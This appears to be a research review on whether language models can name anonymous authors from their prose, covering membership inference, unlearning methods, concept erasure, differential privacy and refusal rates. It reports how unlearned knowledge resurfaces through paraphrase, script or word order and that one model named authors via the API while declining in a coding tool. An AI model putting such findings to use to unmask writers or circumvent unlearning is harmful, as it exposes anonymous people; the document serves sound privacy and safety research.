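A rating can predict better than activity because the activity count covers only one year and one forum. The user may have written far more elsewhere, and developers may have trained on some forums and not others. One model's ratings also predict which reviewers another model can name. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 35% of public reviews by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, and for 4% of the rest. This suggests that the ratings largely reflect how much public text exists by or about a person,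 since both companies' training data would include such text.

Familiarity is ambiguous in the same way as fame, because the model's rating of a name doesn't show how the model learned it. Familiarity is also far from enough to identify an account, since Opus 5.5 failed to identify more than half of the familiar accounts in the imitation experiment.

#### What reasoning adds

Reasoning helps most when a model has learned only a little about a person. Desai and colleagues found a large gain for Fable 5.2 on such people's accounts, but it came mostly at the highest reasoning setting and was measured on only 19 accounts. For accounts at the same level of familiarity, Opus 5.5 gained 21 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon gained 12.

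Those two models also gained 11 or 12 points on accounts they rated as very familiar, where Fable 5.2 had little room to improve. So models don't always produce even a familiar writer's name immediately.

The same thing happens with rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from popular ones (99.5%). Without reasoning, it recalled only 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Reasoning recovered far fewer facts that the models had not stored, so it probably helped mainly by letting them recall facts already in their weights.

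*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways that reasoning helps a model recall an answer. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts can help it retrieve the answer. If the extra computation helps the model name an author, it may be strengthening a weak link between style and name. If related facts help, the model may be recalling who posts in a forum and which opinions they hold, then choosing the person who fits. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length would distinguish between these explanations. If the model invents a related fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

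### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Exposure studies rely on rough substitutes for the training data, whereas membership inference directly tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest test computes the model's loss on the text and guesses that a low loss means the text was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so a model will have a lower loss on a standard legal notice it wasn't trained on than on a difficult poem it was trained on.

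A better test compares the model with a reference model that did not train on the document:

score(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d)

Here L is the average log probability per token that a model gives to document d. Both models give an easy document a high L, so the effect of how easy it is largely cancels out. A high score means the target model predicts the document better than the reference model does, as would be expected if the target had trained on it.

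By 2024, researchers had good reason to doubt that such tests worked on pretraining data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, describe how many benchmarks had counted documents from before a model's cutoff as members of the training data and later documents as non-members. The two groups differed in subject and vocabulary, and classifiers that didn't use the model at all could beat the best published tests. When both groups came from the same source and period, most tests scored close to chance. A model is usually trained on a document only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so this changes its loss on that document very little compared with how much loss varies between documents.

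Banaei and colleagues then measured that effect with a randomized experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model with openly available training data. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents included. For comparison, they used the developer's original run, which was almost identical but did not include the inserted documents.

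In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared only once. Training on a document raised its log probability by an average of 0.022 nats (0.03 bits) per token relative to its partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The table shows how well this gain could be detected with different references. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the 5% significance level.

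| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | not reported |
| Published version from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model retrained with the data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, which no outsider would have for a commercial model, the test could seldom show whether a particular document was in the training text. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 52% for short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only to 5.5% for full research papers.

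Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. A document's effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the test detected 79% of papers that appeared eight times. The effect faded as training continued, and documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Post-training removed only about a tenth of what remained.

Research papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted also became easier to predict, by 0.042 nats per token, probably because the model had trained on many similar papers. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the one from inserting a paper itself. Comparing the inserted papers with unseen Wikipedia pages, for example, would therefore greatly overstate the evidence that the model had trained on those particular papers.

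### Pooling one writer's documents

A writer may care less about any single post than about whether a company trained on their work at all. Pooling the documents makes a weak test stronger. Suppose that a writer's documents score, on average, 0.05 standard deviations higher than comparable documents that the model has not seen. For a single document, this standardized gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.51, slightly worse than Banaei and colleagues' test with loss alone. If the writer has n documents and their scores are independent, the evidence is

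z = 0.05 × √n

With 400 documents, z is 1, and chance would produce a result at least that high about 16% of the time. With 3,600 documents, z is 3, and that probability falls to about 0.1%. Many people have posted 3,600 comments, though few have published that many articles. Branwen's 11,000 comments on one forum would give a z of about 5.

The assumption of independence is doing a lot of work here. One person's documents share habits and subjects, so if a model finds one of them unusually easy to predict, it will probably find the others easy too. If r is the correlation between the scores of any two of the documents, the formula becomes

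z = 0.05 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) · r))

With a correlation of 0.01, 3,600 documents give a z of 0.49, and no number of documents can raise it above 0.5. A larger collection also can't correct a bad comparison. If the writer's prose is simply plainer than the comparison group's, more documents will make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

The best comparison would be with the same writer's unpublished drafts from the same period and on the same subjects. But a model that has learned the writer's habits from published posts may also predict the drafts better, as happened with the research papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted. This shared gain makes it harder to prove that a company used particular posts, because it hides part of the effect. It is also the most interesting quantity for studying whether models represent individual writers. One could train two otherwise identical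 models, one with a person's public posts and one without, then measure how much better the first predicts that person's private writing on new subjects. Banaei and colleagues did not group their documents by author, so this gain can't be measured from their results.

### Recognition without membership, and membership without recognition

A model that correctly names the author of a text wasn't necessarily trained on that text. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for thousands of ICML reviews that had never been public. A correct answer doesn't strictly prove that the model was trained on anything by that person, either. The training data could mention a specialist only in conference programmes and other people's citations, and the model could still link the opinions in a review to that specialist. A blogger who suspects that a company trained a model on their archive therefore needs a membership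 test with suitable controls, not just a correct guess from a chatbot.

A text's presence in the training data doesn't prove that the model can recognize its author either. A post may have been included without its author's name, or with the name in a place where the model learned little from it about recognizing the author. Fable 5.2 failed to name the account behind 31% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 recent posts in the same forum, although its training data presumably included much of what they had written. A membership test could still succeed for those users, because it requires only a small rise in the probability of their words, which can occur without the model connecting the words to anyone.

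## Can the link to a name be erased from a trained model?

A writer whom a chatbot can identify might ask its developer to remove that ability without retraining the whole model. The developer would want to keep the model's other abilities with prose, such as describing a style or drafting a letter in the user's own voice. If an edit stopped the model from naming the writer but preserved what it had learned about their style, that would show that the link to the name is separate from the knowledge of the style.

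### What would count as success

After a successful edit, the model would name the chosen writers no more often than comparable writers it has never encountered. It could still judge whether two texts have the same author, describe how a text is written, and rewrite a text in the style of a sample. The edit would also have to last through some further training, because developers often fine-tune their models and anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights.

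If a model has forgotten a writer, it should score the same on that writer's passages as on passages by writers it never knew. When it chooses from ten possible names for each passage, that score is about 10% rather than zero, or a little more if the passages contain clues. Now suppose it chooses wrongly for all 200 passages by writers it was meant to forget, but gives their names as often as any others for passages by other people. Chance would produce 200 wrong answers less than once in a billion attempts, so the model must still be recognizing the writers in order to avoid their names.

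Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, use a different standard, under which an unlearned model should give the same probabilities as a model trained on everything except the forgotten material. This may not be enough for the writer. If a developer removes the nurse's blog posts but keeps the news stories about her campaign, a model trained on what remains would meet this standard but could still name her from an unsigned post about the hospital merger.

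### Telling authors apart, looking up a name and saying it

A developer could try to remove a model's ability to tell authors apart, its ability to link a style to a name, or only its tendency to output the name.

Telling authors apart can't be removed while the model keeps its understanding of style, because differences between authors are differences of style. Suppose a model can imitate a writing sample, A. It must then give higher probabilities to text in A's style. To check whether the same person wrote another text, B, one can measure

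log P(B | A) − log P(B | C)

where C is a sample by someone else on a similar subject. If the result is positive, B is more probable after A than after C, which is evidence that A and B share an author. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, built a working method on this principle. They used a model's log probabilities to measure how well the style of one text transfers to another, without training the model to recognize authors. For verification, this worked much better than simply asking models of similar size. With large enough models, it was competitive with or better than encoders trained for the task in most settings.

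Even if a developer trained a model to answer "I can't tell" when asked whether two texts had the same author, the model's probabilities would still contain the answer. A model could lose the ability to tell two formal writers apart and still distinguish formal prose from casual prose, but it would then also be worse at imitating those writers.

The name is easier to separate in principle because it is arbitrary. Frequent use of "upon" doesn't imply the name Hamilton, and a model without the name could still continue one of his letters. If two obscure bloggers had swapped names before training, the model would have learned the same two styles with the names reversed.

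To remove the lookup in practice, a developer would have to break the connection from the style to the name and remove any facts about the writer that could lead the model to the name. The developer would also have to break the connection from the name to the style, because otherwise somebody could still test an unsigned letter against each candidate's name in turn. A model that has fully lost the link should therefore be able to imitate the writer from a sample, but not from the name alone.

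The easiest approach is to stop a model from saying a name, which is all that refusal training attempts. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) describes a similar approach that fine-tunes models on answers with asterisks in place of the author's name and five other important words. The models stopped naming the chosen authors, even when the questions were paraphrased. When Llama 2 had to forget two authors, a score for its answers about other authors barely changed, from 0.826 to 0.820. These results don't show whether the model had lost the names or had learned to print asterisks in their place.

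### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Most unlearning methods change the weights through further training. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. For each prompt x and unwanted answer y, it minimizes

L_GA = E[log P_θ(y | x)]

where P_θ is the probability under the current weights and E is the average over the examples. To remove a link to a name, x would be a passage followed by "Who wrote this?" and y would be the writer's name.

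This loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the name's probability long after it is practically zero, which damages the rest of the model.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a gentler loss, usually called NPO. It comes from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected ones:

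L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (P_θ(y | x) / P_0(y | x))^β)]

P_0 is the probability under the original weights, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. If r is the ratio P_θ/P_0, the push on each answer is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times as strong as under gradient ascent. The two are equal at the start, when r is 1. With β at 0.5, the push is only 18% as strong as under gradient ascent once the answer has become a hundred times less probable. The smaller β is, the more the method behaves like gradient ascent.

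Developers usually add a term to the training objective that penalizes changes to the model's behaviour on material it should keep. For authorship, that material could include passages by other writers, labelled with their names, and exercises in describing and imitating the prose of the writers the model is being trained to forget.

Both methods can appear to work when they haven't. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied them to a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had learned facts about invented people. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about someone's parents by repeating the word "always", which standard measures scored as perfect forgetting. After NPO, the model's probability of its original answer, that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but it still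 answered, "She mainly writes in English."

Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. When training makes one answer less likely, others become more likely, and the biggest increases tend to go to answers that were already likely, including paraphrases. Names can be paraphrased too, so training a model not to answer "George Eliot" could make it more likely to answer "Mary Ann Evans", her real name, or "the author of *Silas Marner*".

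The proposed remedy is to train against the model's own most confident answers as well as the original answer. This would suppress "Mary Ann Evans" too. But once every name for Eliot has been suppressed, the model's next most confident answer might be Elizabeth Gaskell, another Victorian novelist, and suppressing her name would be a mistake.

Cong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage done by suppressing answers. Let ρ be the probability that a model trained without the forgotten material would give the suppressed answers, and let α be the probability that unlearning allows them. If α is smaller than ρ, the unlearned model's probabilities differ from that model's by at least ρ − α. Suppose a model that had never seen Eliot's work would attribute one of her passages to Gaskell with 30% probability. If unlearning limits the suppressed names, including Gaskell's, to 1% in total, the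 unlearned model is off by at least 29 percentage points. Suppressing fewer names does less harm to the model's ability to recognize other people, but suppressing too few leaves a way to identify Eliot.

### Why the standard benchmark doesn't test recognition

Researchers often test unlearning on invented authors, which makes the results sound more relevant to authorship than they are. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 create 200 authors from set attributes, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs, and write 20 questions and answers about each one. They fine-tuned a model on all 200 and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned another model on only the remaining authors. Nobody had written about these people before, so the researchers know exactly what each model has learned about them.

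The dataset contains no text presented as the authors' own writing. GPT-4 wrote every answer, so the authors have no prose styles to recognize. GPT-4 was also instructed to put the author's full name in the question. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a model can recall facts about a named author, rather than attribution, which means identifying an author from prose.

Some of the questions do require a name, such as the full name of an author who was born in Taipei on a given date and writes about leadership. In an example from *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), a model unlearned with NPO still gave the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa, with one part repeated. This is relevant to how a model might identify the nurse by matching facts to a person, but it doesn't involve recognizing style.

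On the benchmark, erasure gets harder as the number of people to forget grows. The table gives scores that Cong and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Forget quality measures how closely the model's answers about the forgotten authors resemble those of a model that never learned about them, with 1 as the best score. Utility combines the model's performance on other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

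| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Utility, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | about 0 | 0.58 | about 0 | 0.56 |
| Trained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Cong and colleagues' method | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Using gradient ascent to make the model forget 20 authors left it useless. Negative preference optimization (NPO) did better on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, with a forget quality of 0.56 for 20 authors, although the model's utility still fell from 0.69 to 0.54.

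Cong and colleagues' own method leaves the original weights unchanged. Two small helper models estimate how much the material to be forgotten contributes to each possible next token, and the system subtracts that amount as it generates text. A company could use this in a chatbot that it runs. It would not help with a model whose weights are public, because anyone could run the model without the correction.

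Maini and colleagues are most hopeful about erasing the link for private people who appear only a few times in the training data. But models are best at recognizing prolific writers, as the Reddit results showed, so the links that most need removing were probably learned from a great deal of text.

### How durable unlearning is

*SoK* (2025) divides unlearning methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that aim to suppress it. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that methods intended to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

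Whether a model appears to have forgotten an answer can depend on how the question is written. In an example from *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers used Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet to make a model forget an invented author's genre. The likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. Word order also mattered. After unlearning, the likelihood that a model would name an author born in Baku was 0.827 for a request beginning "Tell me" and 0.621 for a reordered question.

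If links to names behave the same way, a model trained not to answer "Who wrote this?" might still fill in a byline. If that training used a columnist's articles, the model might still recognize her emails. A fair test would use both new ways of asking and new kinds of writing.

Further training is a harder test of unlearning than prompting, because it can expose knowledge that no prompt reveals. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, note that researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned concepts through careful probing or adversarial techniques. They also say that their own method needs more testing against retraining. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the field is at an early stage and has not settled how to define and evaluate unlearning. A developer therefore could not assume that erased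 links to names would stay erased, though this evidence doesn't prove that they would return.

### Unlearning the style of Dutch novels

The experiment closest to removing a writer's style comes from copyright research. EU law protects an author's expressive choices as well as the exact words, so a model can infringe copyright without copying a sentence. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning removes those choices too.

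They took about 500 passages from works by eleven Dutch authors published before 1900 and had AI models translate them into modern Dutch and English. They fine-tuned two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one on the Dutch translations and one on the English. Each prompt described a scene and asked for it in the style of the work or author, and the target answer was the translated passage. They then used NPO to make the models forget about 130 of the passages while keeping about 350. GPT-5-nano compared the models' output with the source passages and scored the similarity of writing style and narrative voice from 0 to 1.

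| Works | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.18 English, 0.08 Dutch | 1.00 English, 0.97 Dutch | about 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Retained | 0.30 English, 0.23 Dutch | 0.99 English, 0.97 Dutch | about 0.83 to 0.86 |

Unlearning therefore greatly reduced the resemblance to the forgotten works, while the models' output for the other prompts stayed very similar to the retained works. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that some trace of the forgotten style remains. However, their equivalence tests only failed to show that the scores had returned to their original level, which does not prove that a difference remained.

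It's harder to say how much of this result concerns style. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced nearly every passage word for word, and an exact copy has the same style as the original. Unlearning eliminated exact copies of the forgotten passages, which would have lowered the style scores even if the models had never learned a general style. The English model still copied 55% of the retained passages exactly. AI translation probably also gave the works some stylistic habits in common.

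The experiment had models turn a description of a scene into prose, and never asked them to name an author. But Scharrenberg and Sun's design could be adapted to do so. They removed every work by some authors and only certain books by others. If a model forgot one novel but could still write like that novel's author on new subjects, that would suggest it stores the author's style separately from the text of each book.

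### Erasing author labels from activations

Concept erasure changes a model's activations as it runs so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen property from them. The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than one that ignores the activations if and only if every class has the same average activation. If the classes are authors, the average over Woolf's passages must equal the average over Eliot's and over every other author's.

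The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for an author depends only on that author's average activation. If all authors have the same average activation, they all get the same average score. The usual loss functions are convex, so varying the score around that average can only increase the expected loss. The best linear classifier therefore gives the same answer for every passage.

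LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all authors. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the author labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation, h. Applying this at every layer prevents a later layer from recovering the property from the text.

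The guarantee doesn't rule out every linear rule for telling two writers apart. Suppose that, along some direction, Woolf's passages always score 0, while Eliot's score −1 nine times out of ten and 9 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But with equal numbers of passages from each writer, attributing scores below −0.5 to Eliot and the rest to Woolf would be right 95% of the time. A linear probe fitted in the usual way, by minimizing a convex loss, would miss this rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise warns that a linear score may still rank members of two groups correctly after their averages have become equal.

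Non-linear classifiers can recover even more. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), one identified a binary attribute with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% afterwards, where chance is 50%. Two methods designed to stop such classifiers reduced that accuracy to about 54%, while accuracy on the main task fell from about 76% to 74%. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), a non-linear classifier recovered gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. Language models are also non-linear, so their later layers might be able to use what remains.

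#### The cost of erasing many authors

LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions when it erases the distinction between k authors. Each author has an average activation, and once we know how k − 1 of these differ from the overall average, we can calculate how the last one differs. The differences therefore span at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing one writer, with everyone else treated as a single group, removes at most one dimension.

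A typical model with several billion parameters has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream. Erasing the labels of 1,000 authors could remove 999 of those dimensions, or about 24%, at every layer. Erasing all 3,672 names on the ICML reviewer list could remove 3,671, or about 90%, and erasing 4,097 names could remove all 4,096.

These are upper limits, and a dimension may contain little useful information. The 1,000 averages might differ mainly along 50 directions, such as formality, sentence length and subject matter. Averages estimated from a limited number of passages would be noisy enough to spread over all 999 dimensions unless the developer discarded the smaller ones. But removing only the main 50 would be no better, because the model needs those directions to describe and imitate style.

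LEACE also targets the model's ability to tell authors apart rather than the link to a name, because author labels capture how people write and what they write about. The weights connect that information to a name, so changing the weights is a more promising way to remove the link, despite the problems with unlearning.

### Removing race and gender directions

Removing one or two directions can work well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job applicants. Simple instructions to avoid bias worked in artificial tests but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% by race or gender, favouring Black and female applicants.

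Karvonen and Marks found one direction for race and one for gender by comparing a model's average activations for different groups in a simple synthetic dataset. For each direction u, they replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (u·v − m) · u

where m is halfway between the two groups' averages along that direction. This gives every applicant the same neutral value. They applied it at every token and layer in four open models. The remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

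The edit also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in a college's alumni group. This is somewhat surprising, since Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on stated attributes transferred poorly to natural conversations. But Karvonen and Marks measured hiring decisions, and an edit can remove an attribute's influence on a decision while leaving the attribute readable. They say the models may still represent race and gender.

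Setting the directions to a neutral value lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Deleting the directions instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to stop a model from acting on a few broad attributes of a writer. Researchers could also use it to test the middle view, by checking whether neutralizing gender, nationality and age sharply reduces a model's success at naming authors. Removing the link to individual writers is harder, because there are thousands of them and each would need a separate direction. Neutralizing one writer's direction would also remove some of what makes their prose distinctive, so the model might no longer be able to imitate a sample of it.

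### Removing the name of a face

Researchers have come closer to removing a link to a name in models that process images. Cai and colleagues worked with CLIP, a network that gives an image and its caption similar vectors. To make it forget Elon Musk, they changed the weights so that pictures of Musk no longer matched captions with his name. They calculated the change once and applied it to a single layer, which they chose because it mattered a lot for Musk and had little effect on other material.

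They used the same method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a chatbot that processes images with a version of CLIP. They made it forget ten celebrities, one at a time, and tested it on 100 photographs of each. Its accuracy in naming the forgotten person fell from 99.5% to an average of 2.8%. General performance fell slightly on two benchmarks (from 61.3 to 60.2 and from 63.0 to 60.0), but by about an eighth on a test of perception.

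Making CLIP forget one person also affected other people's names somewhat, lowering its accuracy on a general set of celebrities from 61.4% to 58.3%. Gradient ascent, at the higher of two learning rates, lowered it much further, to 24.9%.

A face is like a writing style in that a model can recognize and describe either one without identifying whose it is. But LLaVA has a separate component for images, and Cai and colleagues edited only that component, so the language model presumably kept all its facts about Musk. A text model has no separate component for style, because the same words convey both style and content.

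The edit may also have removed more than the name, by damaging the model's ability to tell Musk's face from other people's. Asking the edited model whether two photographs show the same person would help settle this. Cai and colleagues do not claim that the identities are completely gone, and they acknowledge that adversarial prompts might recover them.

### Testing removal on real writers

No published study appears to have tried to remove a language model's link between a writing style and a name, and then tested whether the model could still recognize the style. Researchers could adapt TOFU's design for this by replacing its facts about invented authors with prose by real authors.

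The researchers would recruit 300 people who have published very little and collect texts from each on several subjects. They would fine-tune an open model on texts by 200 of them, with the writer's name at the end of each text, and leave the other 100 out of training. If the model could then name the 200 writers from new texts on different subjects, the researchers would try to remove the link between 20 of the names and their writing. They would also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on texts by only the other 180, to show how a model behaves if it never learned those 20 links.

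| Test | The 20 forgotten writers | The 180 retained writers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the author of a new text from ten names | Falls to the rate for unknown writers | No change |
| Imitate a writer, given only the name | No closer to the writer than the twin's attempt | No change |
| Judge whether two texts have the same author | No change | No change |
| Describe the style of a text | No change | No change |
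| Imitate a writer, given a sample | No change | No change |

The texts used for unlearning should cover different subjects from those used for testing. Otherwise, the model could pass the test by forgetting that a certain person writes about beekeeping. A separate classifier should evaluate the imitations.

To check whether the link was gone, the researchers would retrain the model on signed texts by ten of the forgotten writers and test it on the other ten, about whom the retraining would contain no information. If the model began to name those other ten again and the twin, after the same retraining, did not, the link must have survived in the model's weights.

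A link learned in a few hours of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned from years of someone's posts during pretraining. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with well-known writers whom the model could already name. They would have no twin model for comparison, because making one would require pretraining the model again without those writers. Instead, they would have to use texts by equally practised but unknown writers to estimate how the model would respond if the link were erased.

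## Do changes to training data, refusals and rewriting prevent identification?

Unlearning and concept erasure are meant to undo what a model has already learned. A developer could instead change the training data or procedure so that the model never learns to link a style to a name, or train the model to decline questions about authorship. Writers can't do any of this, but they can disguise a text before anyone shows it to a model.

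### Removing names or a person's writing

The simplest change is to delete bylines, signatures and usernames before training. If models learn to link a style to a name mainly from text that includes both, this would remove most of the direct examples. Some would remain, because people quote columnists by name and repeat parts of a blogger's post in replies. If every name were also deleted from running text, a model could provide very little information about particular people and could no longer credit quotations to their authors.

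Replacing usernames does less damage, but if a forum member always becomes "User 4817", the model can still learn how User 4817 writes, and one unedited page elsewhere might reveal who that is. Using a different substitute in each thread, but the same one throughout a thread, would keep conversations readable and make it harder for the model to connect one person's posts.

Leaving out everything a person wrote is a more thorough measure, but the evidence that it would prevent identification is indirect. Desai and colleagues found that models seldom name people they rate as unfamiliar. That finding may not apply to a well-known novelist if a developer leaves out the novelist's books but keeps thousands of reviews of them. Measuring the effect of exclusion directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with a person's writing and one without it.

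Excluding people's writing from training data also protects them only from future models. Deleting old posts from the web does not change the weights of existing models, and other sites may have kept copies.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, without the developer having to find that record first. Training involves chance, so the same data could produce many slightly different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

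P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

S could be the set of all models that name the nurse as the author of a particular unsigned post. The smaller ε is, the less her record can change the probability of getting such a model. The number δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The usual method separately calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The model still learns patterns that many records share, but the noise hides most patterns that appear in only one record.

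In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Google model this way from the start, on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. Their guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee compares training on the full dataset with training on the same dataset with that sequence blanked out. If training without one of the nurse's sequences had a 1% chance of producing a model that names her, training with it would have at most a 7.4% chance, because e² is about 7.4.

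The guarantee is much weaker for an author than for a sequence. Under the standard bound, ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences a person contributes. With three sequences the factor is e⁶, about 403, which would allow a 1% chance to become a near certainty. An essay of 4,000 tokens fills about four sequences. Sinha and colleagues also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so the essay could count as 28 sequences. These are worst-case limits, and the real effect is probably far smaller, but the bound guarantees practically nothing for someone with hundreds of posts.

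*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, likewise notes that protecting individual examples does not protect a user who contributes many of them. The stronger alternative treats all of one person's texts as a single record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tests this for fine-tuning, where a developer may know which user supplied each text. Web text is harder, because the developer would first have to work out which texts share an author, on a large scale and across websites. Even then, the protection would cover only what a person wrote, not what others wrote about them.

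The table shows some of what VaultGemma lost in quality. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Completing descriptions of everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Sinha and colleagues say that differentially private training now produces models about as good as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Privacy does not explain the whole gap between the private model and Gemma 3, which also benefits from a newer training recipe. The largest loss was on trivia, where answers often depend on facts that few documents mention. The link between an obscure writer's style and name is probably even rarer, so differential privacy would likely weaken it.

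However, Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization, not author recognition. They took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorized text, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every non-private Gemma model they compared had memorized some. Since models can name who wrote texts they never saw in training, a model could pass this test and still recognize authors. A test of recognition would also need a larger model and a non-private version for comparison, because even a non-private model of VaultGemma's size might name hardly anyone.

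### Teaching a model to decline

Teaching a model to decline is much cheaper than changing its pretraining, but how often a model declines depends heavily on how people access it. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when accessed through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the API. Anthropic's systems blocked three of those 14 requests, and the model declined the other 11.

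The researchers ran 500 Reddit comments and 500 public reviews through both routes, choosing more texts by familiar writers than a random sample would contain. In Claude Code, they replaced the tool's standing instructions with their own, switched off its tools and removed the account holder's email address. They used the detailed prompt from the main study and a simple one that just asked who wrote the text. The table counts the replies, except for a few requests that Anthropic's systems blocked or flagged.

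| Texts and prompt | Route | Declined | Said it couldn't tell | Named someone | Named the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, simple | Claude Code | 443 | 23 | 34 | 22 |
| Reddit, simple | API | 77 | 126 | 296 | 157 |
| Reddit, detailed | Claude Code | 199 | 9 | 291 | 145 |
| Reddit, detailed | API | 16 | 2 | 480 | 181 |
| Reviews, simple | Claude Code | 205 | 218 | 64 | 47 |
| Reviews, simple | API | 22 | 168 | 294 | 128 |
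| Reviews, detailed | Claude Code | 268 | 32 | 184 | 97 |
| Reviews, detailed | API | 14 | 28 | 442 | 134 |

A refusal does not show what a model represents. When asked the simple question about the same set of Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right account for 157 comments through the API and 22 through Claude Code. For at least 135 comments, the model could therefore produce the right name but did not do so in Claude Code. Both routes presumably use the same weights. "I can't tell" is no more reliable than an open refusal, since the model gave that answer for 218 reviews through one route and 168 through the other.

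The model mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person in 422 of its 443 refusals and privacy in only six. For reviews, it cited the reviewer's anonymity more often.

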